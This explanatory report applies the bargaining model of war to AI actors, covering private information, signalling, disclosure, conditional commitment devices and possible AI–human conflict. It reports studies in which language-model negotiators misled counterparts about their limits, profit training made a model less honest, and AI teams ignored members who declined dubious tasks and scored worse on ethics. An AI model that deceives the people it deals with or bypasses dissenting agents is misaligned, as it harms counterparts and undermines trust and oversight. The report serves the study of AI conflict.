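# Private information and commitment problems as causes of war, applied to AI actors

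## The bargaining model of war and the question it raises about AI

The bargaining model of war is a framework from international relations theory in which two actors dispute some good and either divide it by agreement or fight over it. Fighting kills people and destroys property, so the winner takes over less than there was to begin with. Political scientists use the model mainly to ask why actors who understand this ever go to war. The leading explanations are private information, which one side has and the other cannot find out, and commitment problems, in which neither side can bind itself to keep its promises. Human governments have always faced both problems. AI systems might avoid them to some degree, because one system could in principle read another's code or run a copy of it. Some researchers on AI conflict have taken up the model for this reason.

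### The puzzle

The political scientist James Fearon gave the model its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He began from the observation that wars are costly yet keep happening, and sorted the usual explanations into three groups. People may be irrational, and neglect the costs of war or misjudge what will cause one. Leaders may collect the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Or leaders may be rational, count all the costs, and still fight.

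Fearon wrote only about rational leaders who take the costs of war into account. He did not think other cases were rare, and he called wars waged by leaders who escape the costs very important empirically. He left these cases out because, he argued, nobody can judge how much irrationality or domestic politics contributed to a war without first knowing what rational leaders would have done in the same position. He thought a clear account of the rational case might even raise scholars' estimate of how much irrationality matters.

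The model idealises its actors in two ways. It assumes they are rational, which Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, takes to mean maximising expected utility. They weigh the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest average value. It also assumes they are unitary, meaning that each state, organisation or AI has one set of preferences and one decision procedure, so whoever decides on war also suffers the losses it causes. Fearon remarked in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would have been a more accurate label for his subject, but he found it cumbersome.

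For actors like these, war looks like a mistake. Suppose a war ends with one side holding 70% of a disputed province. Both sides would have done better to agree to that division beforehand, without fighting. This is true even if the losses from fighting were small, or if both governments thought the prize worth them, because a treaty would have avoided them. The argument fails only for an actor that enjoys fighting for its own sake. A government can prefer war to the present state of affairs and still prefer a good treaty to either. Fearon therefore thought that historians missed the problem when, as they often do, they treated unwanted wars as needing explanation and wanted ones as not.

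### The bargaining range

Nobody knows in advance what territory each side will hold after a war, but some arithmetic shows that a settlement made before the fighting can leave both sides better off than taking that gamble. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the simplest version of this arithmetic and calls the question of why they would fight anyway the "inefficiency puzzle" of war.

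Call the two sides A and B, and let the disputed good have a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting also destroys a fraction d of the good, so the winner gets 1 − d and the loser gets nothing. Assume for now that both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payoff. Then:

- war is worth p(1 − d) to A;
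- war is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) to B.

These payoffs from war add up to 1 − d, while a peaceful division shares out the full 1. Peace therefore saves d, which can make a deal more attractive than fighting.

Now let x be the share that A receives in a settlement, with 1 − x going to B. A prefers the settlement to war if x is greater than p(1 − d). B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than (1 − p)(1 − d), which is the same as saying that x is less than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). Both conditions hold whenever

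p(1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

This interval is the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width, the upper limit minus the lower, is d, the fraction of the good that war would destroy. As long as d is above zero, the range is not empty.

If p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, war is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. Any share for A between 0.48 and 0.68 leaves both better off than war would. That range includes an even split and a share of 0.6 for A, which matches A's probability of winning and leaves A better off by 0.12 and B by 0.08.

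| p | d | War's value to A | War's value to B | Bargaining range (A's share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.588 | 0.392 | 0.588 to 0.608 |

A lopsided balance of power shifts the range of deals both sides prefer to war, but doesn't narrow it. If A is very strong, the range shifts heavily in A's favor. The range narrows when war is less destructive. If fighting would destroy only 2% of the good, the two sides together gain only that 2% by avoiding war, and a small error or suspicion can outweigh the gain.

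The range also doesn't determine which deal the two sides will reach. Suppose B can make A one final offer, and both sides know all the numbers. B will offer 0.48, or slightly more, and keep 0.52, which is 0.20 more than B could expect from war, so B gets the entire saving from avoiding war. If A makes the final offer instead, A demands 0.68 and gets the saving. Both sides want to avoid war but disagree about which deal in the range to choose, so each has a motive to look stronger or more stubborn than it is.

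Fearon's version replaces the single d with separate costs for the two sides, c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, so the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>. He illustrated it with two people who can split $100 by agreement or else pay $20 each for an even chance at the whole sum. The fight is worth $30 to each of them, so in whole dollars every split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 is better for both. This is the same case as the third row of the table, since two payments of $20 use up 40% of the $100. Fearon measured the costs relative to the stakes, so two states with little to win from each other count as having high costs of war even if few people would die.

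The result needs some assumptions, which Fearon listed and thought mild. There must be a true probability p, although the two sides may estimate it differently. The good must be divisible, or money or concessions elsewhere must be able to make up the difference. Neither side may be too fond of risk. The result still holds for actors who dislike risk, because they value a certain share at least as highly as a risk-neutral actor does, so every settlement in the range still beats war. A compulsive gambler might prefer war to these settlements, and Fearon mentioned Hitler as a possible case. Powell later showed that even gamblers would do better with a lottery that has the same odds as war but no destruction, provided the loser could be relied on to accept the result.

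### Why anarchy and expected gain are not enough

If there is a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, one familiar explanation of war looks much weaker. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of the neorealist school of international relations, argued that wars occur because states live under anarchy, with no authority above them to make and enforce law, so nothing prevents them from fighting. Fearon accepted that anarchy matters, but the lack of such an authority only makes war possible. It doesn't explain why two governments would fight when a settlement would be better for both. Anarchy can explain war only through a specific mechanism, such as the lack of anyone to make governments keep their agreements.

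The other explanation, that a government goes to war when it expects to gain by fighting, is incomplete. If p = 0.6 and d = 0.2 as before, and A currently holds 0.4 of the good, war is worth 0.48 to A, so A expects to gain 0.08 by attacking. But B holds 0.6 and could expect only 0.32 from a war, so it would much rather give up 0.08, or even 0.2, than fight. A's expected gain therefore gives it leverage, which should lead to a revised treaty rather than a war. The two sides also cannot both prefer war to the same status quo while they agree on p and d, because A would have to hold less than 0.48 and B less than 0.32, and their shares add up to 1.

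Something must therefore keep the two sides from finding a deal in the range, or from trusting it once they have found it. Fearon offered three candidates:

- **Private information.** One side knows something about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not, and has an incentive to misrepresent it.
- **Commitment problems.** A deal better than war exists, but at least one side would later gain by breaking it, for example because its power is growing or because a surprise attack would pay.
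- **Indivisible stakes.** The disputed good cannot be split into shares that both sides would accept.

Fearon doubted that indivisible stakes were an important cause of war, since governments can usually add side-payments or draw lots. Powell went further and argued that such cases are actually commitment problems.

### What an AI actor is

A and B can be any two parties with preferences, not only states, as long as either might win the contest and fighting has a cost. The contest need not be a war, either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how systems of many AIs can fail, uses "conflict" for any outcome between parties with partly opposed interests that could have been better for one without being worse for another. This definition covers lawsuits and exhausted fisheries as well as bombing.

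Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to AIs on one side and humans on the other. The AI side can be one very capable agent, a swarm of identical agents, or a union, corporation or government of different AIs bound by some agreement. Goldstein considers the structure of the game more important than the structure of the players. In this report, an AI actor is either a single AI system or an organisation that AIs run.

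The bargaining model's assumption that actors are "unitary" is hard to apply to AI. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a home assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, consults another company's model, and sends out a batch of cheap, short-lived agents. The assistant and its copies could count as one actor, because the copies start out identical, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, who write about legal liability, want the law to identify stable units with coherent goals, and they call this "thick" identity. The bargaining model needs much the same thing, because a treaty is of little use if nobody can say which collection of software it binds.

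They propose a company that humans own and AIs run. They expect such companies to become coherent over time, because AI managers would share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and companies that chose badly would run out of money and computing power. This forecast is based on incentives, and no one knows how quickly it would come true.

There is already some evidence that a group of AIs can behave differently from its members. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same business and software tasks to single AI agents and to teams in which agents had different roles, exchanged messages and worked towards a common goal. The teams did better at the business goals but worse at following the ethical guidelines that the developer had published for the model. With Claude Opus 4.1, a since-superseded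 Anthropic model, the single agent's average ethics score was 2.92 points higher than the teams' on a scale from 1 to 7, and 2.27 points higher after the researchers removed every case in which an AI had refused the task. Part of the reason was that when some agents declined to contribute to a dubious proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. These were cooperative office tasks with no bargaining under threat, so the results are not direct evidence about war. They do suggest that a rival who examined one member of an AI organisation, even if it did so carefully, could misjudge what the organisation would do.

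If an AI acts for a human owner, and the AI decides while the owner bears the losses, there is a gap between them similar to the one between leaders and citizens that Fearon set aside. So the unitary-actor assumption is an idealisation for AIs, as it is for states.

### What it would mean to inspect one

An actor's decision procedure is whatever determines what it does in each circumstance. For an AI, this includes its code, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its instructions, and the software that supplies its memory and tools. For an organisation of AIs, it also includes who reports to whom and who may overrule whom. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) groups company bylaws and government constitutions with code and weights, because each can bind its owner to a course of action and outsiders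 can, in principle, read it.

A rival could inspect an AI in several ways, one of which is to read its code. If the program is short, this can be enough to tell how it will act. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes programs that cooperate after checking that the other's code is identical to their own, after proving how the other will act, or after simulating it. Levine argues that programs can be transparent to each other in a way that humans cannot, since humans have to rely on faces, tones of voice, contracts and audits.

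A rival might instead examine the weights, which determine most of a modern AI's behaviour, but transparency is much less useful here. Levine also explains that current training methods produce systems whose own engineers often cannot follow their reasoning except through the text the systems write while working. A rival with access to every weight would therefore still be far from knowing what the AI would do when threatened.

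The rival might instead test a copy of the model by observing how it responds to staged offers, threats and apparent opportunities for betrayal. The rival wouldn't need to understand how the model works internally, but would need some assurance that the copy matches the system in use. The test would also cover only the situations that the tester thought to stage.

In practice access will often be partial. For example, Duclaux and colleagues describe a model that others can question but whose weights they cannot see, and agents that know only that they come from the same company or the same base model. They represent partial access by having each program act on a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. Under full transparency the belief gives the correct program a probability of 1, and under no transparency it is the same whatever the opponent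 is.

Complete access to an AI's decision procedure might reveal how much the AI values the stake and what losses it would accept. Some of the model's numbers would still be uncertain, because the probability p also depends on things outside the AI, such as weapons, power supplies, allies and luck.

### The optimistic hypothesis

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask whether artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs with broadly human abilities or better, would need special help to avoid fighting each other. One reason they report for thinking AGIs might not need help is that they may be much better than humans at proving facts about themselves and binding themselves to agreements.

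Clifton illustrates each ability. An AGI could show what commitments it has already made by copying itself and letting its counterpart inspect the copies until the counterpart was satisfied. Two AGIs could bind themselves to a treaty by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry it out, which Clifton calls a "value handshake". Human governments can do neither, because they cannot copy their leaders for inspection or ensure that their successors share their goals.

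In the worked case, if A and B could prove facts, they could show each other that p is 0.6 and d is 0.2, and neither could gain by pretending to be stronger. If they could also bind themselves to an agreement, a share of 0.55 for A agreed today would still be 0.55 after one of them had doubled its power. If both abilities were complete and both sides chose to use them, private information and broken promises would no longer prevent a deal.

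Clifton and colleagues question this hypothesis. They think AIs may become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect each other or make binding commitments, and that even very capable agents will sometimes have to commit without knowing what their rivals have already committed to.

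## How private information leads to war

### An offer that risks war

When A and B both know p and d, whoever makes the final offer can work out the least the other will accept. If the other side's strength is secret, the proposer has to guess, and a wrong guess can start a war even though some deal would suit both sides.

Suppose again that war destroys a fifth of the good (d = 0.2) and that B makes A a single final offer. A knows how strong it is, but B does not. B believes that A is strong with probability 0.3 and weak with probability 0.7. A strong A would win a war with probability p = 0.8, and a weak A with p = 0.4. Since 0.8 of the good survives a war, fighting is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to a strong A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to a weak one. B therefore need only consider offering 0.64 or 0.32, because a strong A would reject anything in between and a weak A would accept 0.32.

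| B offers A | If A is weak (70%) | If A is strong (30%) | B's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | A accepts, B keeps 0.36 | A accepts, B keeps 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.32 | A accepts, B keeps 0.68 | A fights, war is worth 0.16 to B | 0.524 | 30% |

B does better on average with the low offer, so it accepts a 30% risk of war. Powell calls this a risk-return trade-off, because a larger offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves the proposer with less. B would make the larger offer only if it thought the probability that A was strong was above about 0.62. Both sides are rational and take the cost of war into account. B's ignorance still hurts it, because if it knew A's strength it would offer each type its minimum and average 0.584.

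Private information about things other than military strength can also lead to war. Fearon showed that war can happen when both sides agree on p but the proposer doesn't know how much the other side minds the losses of war. He used this case against the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who had argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength.

### Why B cannot simply ask

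B cannot avoid the gamble just by asking A whether it is strong. If B gave 0.64 to any A that claimed to be strong, a weak A would make the claim too and double its share. Since both types would give the same answer, B would learn nothing and would go back to offering 0.32. A claim would help B only if B could check it.

Economists call such messages cheap talk. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) defines this as costless, nonbinding communication that has no direct effect on payoffs and whose truthfulness nobody can enforce. Cheap talk can still convey information when the two sides' interests are close enough. For example, two drivers who want to avoid a collision have no reason to lie about which way they will swerve. But every type of A wants a bigger offer, and *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves for a related model that costless messages carry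 no information when all types of sender want the same response. The paper also shows that even a very small difference in what a message costs different types can make it partly informative.

Fearon found a similar result in his own model. If one side can announce which interests it would fight for, and the announcement carries no penalty, the other side makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war stays the same. He allowed for exceptions, such as rivals who meet so often that a reputation for honesty is worth keeping.

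His main historical example is July 1914. Germany had secretly endorsed Austria's plans to crush Serbia, and it mattered greatly to Berlin whether Russia and Britain would fight. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. But German leaders knew that Russia would want to sound determined whether or not it would fight. On 18 July, the German foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." When the ambassador in London reported on 26 July that Britain might join the war, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg worried that Britain and France thought Germany was bluffing and would therefore back Russia.

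Bethmann also hid how firmly Germany backed Austria, because revealing it would make Germany look like the aggressor, which could cost him the support of the Social Democrats at home and turn British opinion against him. So he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and pretended to go along with a British proposal for a peace conference. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany could no longer back down easily.

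### Costly signals

To convince B, a strong A must do something a weak A would be unwilling to copy. Fearon lists five common methods: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that a government would lose domestic support for abandoning. Such public commitments require an audience that can punish its leaders, so this method doesn't fit a strictly unitary actor.

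The worked case shows why effective signals are often dangerous. Suppose that once B is sure of A's type, it splits the saving from peace equally with A. A strong A then receives 0.74 and a weak A 0.42. A weak A gains 0.32 by passing for strong, while a strong A gains only 0.10 by accepting this settlement instead of fighting. B therefore cannot tell them apart by whether A burns money, because a sum large enough to deter a weak A is more than a strong A would pay.

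B can tell a strong A from a weak one if A has to risk war, because war is worth only half as much to a weak A. Suppose A mobilises its army in a way that starts a war with probability r. A weak A that bluffs can expect 0.74 − 0.42r, which is less than the 0.42 it gets by being honest only if r is above about 0.76. A strong A would accept that risk, because 0.74 − 0.10r is still more than the 0.64 it expects from war. B therefore learns the truth, but the mobilisation that convinces it also starts a war about three times in four.

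Without signals, B in this example would have made the low offer and fought every strong A, so signalling reduces the overall risk of war from 30% to about 23%. But suppose B had thought A was strong with probability 0.7. Without signals, B would have made the safe offer of 0.64 and avoided war. When signalling is possible, a strong A can do better by mobilising, and the risk of war rises from zero to 53%. Fearon had this danger in mind when he argued that costly signals do not generally remove the risk of miscalculation and can even increase it.

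War can itself be a signal. A small nation may fight a hopeless war to show future attackers that it is hard to subdue. Fearon gives Finland's resistance to the Soviet Union as an example. A rising power may seek a war because nobody will otherwise believe how strong it has become.

### When both sides expect to win

Private information can also make both sides optimistic. If A puts its chance of winning at p and B puts its own chance at q, A will want at least p(1 − d) and B at least q(1 − d). No division can satisfy both if

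p + q > 1/(1 − d),

which is 1.25 when d = 0.2. Two sides that each expect to win with a probability of 0.65 would have nothing to agree on.

Fearon used the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to show how this can happen. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. If the Russians put their chances at 80% (a made-up figure that fits their confidence), the two estimates add up to 130%. During 1903 Japan repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar made no serious concession because he thought Japan would not dare to attack.

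Before the Russo-Japanese War, Japan knew more than Russia did. It had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had gained from a decade of reform and training. According to Fearon, almost all historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had revealed its plan for winning, the plan might no longer have worked.

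### What no procedure can guarantee

A and B might hope to do better with a different procedure, such as a mediator or sealed offers. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that procedures have a limit. In their theorem, a seller and a buyer each know privately what an item is worth to them. Their possible values overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand that a sale would benefit both. The theorem states that no procedure can then do all of the following:

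- bring about a sale whenever the buyer values the item more, and only then;
- leave both sides willing to take part;
- make honesty each side's best policy if the other is honest;
- work without money from outside.

Each side gains by misstating its value, so a bargaining procedure has to reward both sides for honesty. But the gains from trade are not always large enough to cover those rewards.

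The theorem is about sales, which are sometimes not worthwhile, but peace in the bargaining model always saves something. A similar limit still applies in the strong-or-weak case. A procedure that always kept the peace would have to give both types of A the same share on average, because otherwise the type that got less would imitate the other. A strong A will not take part for less than 0.64, so both types must get at least that much. B does not know which type it faces and would win a war with probability 0.48, so it expects 0.384 from fighting and will not take part for less. These minimums add up to 1.024, but the whole good is worth only 1. No procedure can guarantee peace here unless an outsider contributes the extra 0.024.

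If war destroyed more than about 22% of the good instead of 20%, the two minimums could both be met. Fearon cited the theorem for a similar point, suggesting that private information may be harder to overcome when the bargaining range is narrow.

### Language models that bargain with secrets

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested how AI agents bargain when one side has private information. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over how many units the buyer would order and what it would pay. The buyer knew whether demand for the product was high, at 80 units on average, or low, at 40. The seller knew only that the two were equally likely. The agents took turns making offers, with messages attached, for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The agents' instructions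 explained the game fully but gave no strategy.

A buyer with high demand has a motive to pretend that demand is low so that the seller will ask for less. Under the mathematical benchmark that Liang and Xu used, perfectly rational bargainers would settle in 1.25 rounds on average. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, but they took 2.98 rounds. In the main experiment, each round of delay made a deal less valuable, and with this reduction included, the agents lost about a third of the possible gains.

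Some agents used their private information as the theory predicts. Liang and Xu classified the buyers' reasoning and found that low-demand buyers tried to signal their demand in 64.7% of their turns on average, compared with 21.9% for high-demand buyers. High-demand buyers imitated low-demand buyers in 13.8% of their turns, while low-demand buyers imitated high-demand buyers in only 1.3%.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) studied honesty by having five models bargain over groceries and varying which side knew the other's limit, meaning the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would accept. At least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal in every condition. Agents that knew both limits misled the other side about their own, scoring between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale where 0 is outright lying, 2 is withholding information without lying and 4 is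 full openness. But the uninformed side usually got more than half of the gains, the opposite of what game theory predicts, because the informed side made concessions in response to its opponent's ambitious opening offers.

These agreement rates are weak evidence that AIs would avoid war. In both experiments, an agent that refused a deal got nothing, whereas a strong A that refuses B's low offer can expect 0.64 from fighting. The grocery experiment was also easier than the setting of the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, because the buyer's limit was always above the seller's and the same price, set between their two ranges, would have suited both every time.

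Training may make agreement less common. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as either buyer or seller, it got better prices and became less honest. When they trained it in both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals than before and total gains fell by up to 14% of the amount available.

Agents also behave differently when the game lets them use force. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) put language models in a repeated security dilemma, in which steps that make one side safer make the other less safe. The paper reports that wars often broke out early, before the agents could have learned much about each other. Having more than two powers raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points.

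More information doesn't always help. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) gave ten models different amounts of information about each other. In price bargaining with four messages, GPT-5.1 reached agreement 70% of the time when it knew only whether a profitable deal existed, and 93.3% of the time when it knew both sides' exact limits. But in auctions with three buyers and three sellers, exact information led sellers to ask for more and most buyers to offer less. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when it knew only how the traders ranked, but 64.1% when it had exact information.

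### Same facts, different conclusions

Fearon names two reasons besides private information why two sides might disagree about who would win. Leaders may let emotion or patriotism bias their estimates, or analysts with the same information may reach different conclusions because war is so complicated. He does not count either as a fully rational explanation. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs. Disagreement that comes from complexity is therefore a case of bounded rationality, meaning that the analysts have a limited ability to reason about a hard problem.

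Sharing data can resolve disagreements between AIs that come from having different information, but not those that come from interpreting the same information differently. Two copies of one model that pooled everything they knew would probably make similar estimates of how a war would go. Two AIs with different designs and training might still disagree after inspecting each other's files. Humans and AIs could disagree in the same way.

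There is some indirect evidence that AI models given the same facts may reach different conclusions. Liang and Xu gave models from different companies the same instructions and numbers, and the buyer's share of the gains averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Erdogan and colleagues had two agents trade several goods. When the agents learned the exact values each other put on the goods, their joint gains fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol but rose from 72.1% to 85.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. These results show how models act on shared facts, but not whether they would make different estimates of who would win a war.

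Argument can sometimes settle such a disagreement. In one negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues describe, GPT-5.1 stated that no trade could benefit both sides. A Gemini model disputed this and secured an exchange with the largest possible joint gain. Both models could check the answer by arithmetic. But a forecast about a war depends on weapons nobody has used in battle and on how third parties will react, so two capable AIs might argue about it for a long time without either finding an error.

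### Powell's two objections

Powell accepts that private information explains important features of many wars, but he sees two serious gaps. The first is that it explains long wars poorly. If two sides fight because they are unsure of each other's strength, they should learn it by fighting and then settle. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Powell cites a later study by Fearon himself, which found that after a few years the fighters in an insurgency usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve quite well, so something other than private information must keep them fighting.

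The second gap is that some wars seem to start because one side has learned what kind of opponent it faces. This should not happen in the standard model, because a fully informed B can concede the minimum A will accept, however large, and keep the whole surplus from avoiding war.

Powell argues that Britain's behaviour before the Second World War does not fit this pattern. In the 1930s British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, they became more certain about his aims and less willing to concede. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

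Powell grants that uncertainty on Germany's side could account for the events of 1939, since Britain had given way over Czechoslovakia and Hitler might have expected it to do so again over Poland. He finds it much harder to explain Germany's plans for an all-out air offensive and invasion in the summer of 1940 this way, because by then Britain had shown that it would fight. He concludes that such wars involve an early information problem and a second problem that remains after the uncertainty is gone. If he is right, an AI that inspected a rival and found an opponent it was unwilling to accommodate might attack sooner than if it had not looked.

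## Whether AIs would disclose what they know

Private information would stop causing wars if the side that had it could prove it and chose to. An honest inspection of its forces would expose a weak side that claimed to be strong. An AI might be able to prove things about itself that no government can prove about itself, but it would still need a reason to reveal them. Economists have studied when people choose to reveal private information, mostly in markets where sellers know more than buyers.

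### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and the economist Paul Milgrom, in a separate paper the same year, argued that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods at no cost will all end up revealing it. The seller with the best goods offers proof because buyers would otherwise assume the goods are average. Buyers then know that a silent seller does not have the best goods, so the second-best seller gains by offering proof too, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. It stops at the seller with the worst goods, because buyers can already infer their quality from the seller's silence.

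The same reasoning applies to military strength. Suppose A has one of four strengths, all equally likely, and war destroys a fifth of the good as before. B offers A what war is worth to A plus half the saving from peace. If A is silent, B assumes A has the average strength of the types that have not yet offered proof.

| A's chance of winning | War's value to A | B's offer if A proves its strength | B's offer if A and all weaker types stay silent |
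|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The strongest type of A gets 0.74 by proving its strength, which is more than it would get by fighting or staying silent. B then offers a silent A only 0.42, so the next strongest type also does better by proving its strength, and so does the type below that. Only the weakest type gains nothing from proof, and by then B already knows its type. B therefore knows the strength of every A, and there is no war.

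In the strong-or-weak case, where B makes a single final offer, proof would also remove the 30% risk of war, because B would offer 0.64 to an A that proved its strength and 0.32 to any other. A strong A would gain nothing from this, because it gets 0.64 whether it fights or proves its strength. It would have a reason to withhold proof of its strength only if disclosing it caused even a small loss.

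### What the argument needs

Unravelling depends on several conditions:

- A can prove its strength at little or no cost, in a form that it could not fake.
- B knows that A can do this, and so treats silence as a sign of weakness.
- Every type of A wants B to think it stronger than it is, and A knows how B will respond.
- The proof tells B nothing else that it could use against A.

If B thinks A might have no proof to give, a strong A can stay silent without looking weak. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, show that telling the truth is no longer an equilibrium when the audience is unsure what the sender knows. Very complex AIs might raise a similar doubt. Clifton suggests that their willingness to fight could depend on facts nobody can summarise, so a rival could discover it only by simulating what they would do, which would take a lot of computing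 power. If such an AI stayed silent, its rival could not tell whether it was weak or strong but unable to prove it.

A sender may also not know what its audience wants to hear. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) points out that silence can then be the safer choice for a firm. Governments can be in the same position, as Germany was in July 1914. Proof of its support for Austria might have deterred Russia but turned Britain against Germany.

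*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) cites a more general result. Hagenbach and colleagues proved that unravelling is certain if the types that want to pass for one another never form a circle. A circle would arise if weak states wanted to look strong to deter attackers while strong states wanted to look weak to lure attackers into a trap.

### When proof exposes a weak point

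Suppose a strong A can prove its strength only by admitting inspectors, who will also see a weak point in its defences. B could attack that point whether or not the two sides go to war, which would raise B's payoff by 0.1 and lower A's by the same amount. After an inspection, B would offer 0.64, A would accept, and B would then attack, leaving A with 0.54. A strong A does better to refuse the inspection and fight, which gives it 0.64. B therefore learns nothing and offers 0.32, so the 30% risk of war remains even though A could have proved its strength.

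B's final offer leaves B with the whole saving from peace, so any loss from exposure is enough to keep a strong A silent. If B split the saving equally, a strong A would get 0.74 before the attack on its weak point, and it would withhold proof only if it stood to lose more than 0.1 from exposure.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton 2023), the later version of the paper, sets out a similar case adapted from the political scientists Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar. Country 1 offers to split a territory with country 2, and they go to war if country 2 refuses. War costs them c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> respectively. Country 2 wins with probability p<sub>S</sub> if it is strong and p<sub>W</sub> if it is weak, and only country 2 knows which it is. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would gain from a sneak attack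 on the right place but lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it will not attack on a guess. Inspectors would discover both how strong country 2 is and where its weak point is.

Let q be the probability that country 2 is strong. Country 1 makes an offer that only a weak opponent would accept if

q < (p<sub>S</sub> − p<sub>W</sub>) / (p<sub>S</sub> − p<sub>W</sub> + c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>).

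Suppose country 2 has a 0.8 chance of winning if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, and war costs each side 0.1. Country 1 then gambles on a low offer whenever q, the probability that country 2 is strong, is below two-thirds. A strong country 2 rejects that offer and fights, with an expected payoff of p<sub>S</sub> − c<sub>2</sub>. If it let the inspectors in, country 1 would offer it exactly the same amount and then attack the weak point they found. Country 2 would gain nothing from the inspection and would suffer the damage from the attack.

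DiGiovanni and Clifton think AIs may have the same problem. To prove a single fact about itself, an AI might have to hand over its source code, or all the parameters of a neural network that has no cleanly separate parts. A rival could then search this material for weaknesses. If country 2 could show its strength while hiding its weak point, unravelling would work again. Clifton cautions that limiting a disclosure in this way may be difficult.

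### Disclosure with conditions attached

A strong A would accept inspection if B first bound itself not to exploit what it saw. DiGiovanni and Clifton call this conditional disclosure. Suppose the terms are that A gets 0.68 if it proves to be strong and 0.34 if it proves to be weak, and that B leaves the weak point alone. The procedure then has four steps:

1. A learns its own type. Each side then chooses a device, which is a binding set of rules such as a computer program, without seeing the other's choice.
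2. A's device reads B's. If B's device contains the agreed terms, A's device reveals A's true type, including the weak point. Otherwise it reveals nothing.
3. B's device reads A's. If A's device is also the agreed one, B's device gives A the share that matches its type and does not attack the weak point.
4. If one side has submitted a different device, the other side's device punishes it by holding it to the lowest payoff it can.

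Each device checks which device the other side has submitted, not what that device has decided. If devices checked decisions, each might wait for the other to disclose first. When there are more than two sides and one deviates, the others still reveal their types to one another so that they can coordinate the punishment. They reveal nothing to the deviator, because it could use that information to reduce the harm from the punishment. They do not need to know the deviator's type to punish it.

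Everyone gains from these terms. A strong A gets 0.68 instead of 0.64, and a weak A gets 0.34 instead of 0.32. B averages 0.558, compared with 0.524 when it gambles on a low offer.

### The folk theorem

Game theorists use the name "folk theorem" for results showing that the threat of punishment can sustain a wide range of outcomes. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove one for devices that can disclose conditionally. A set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if, and only if, it meets two requirements:

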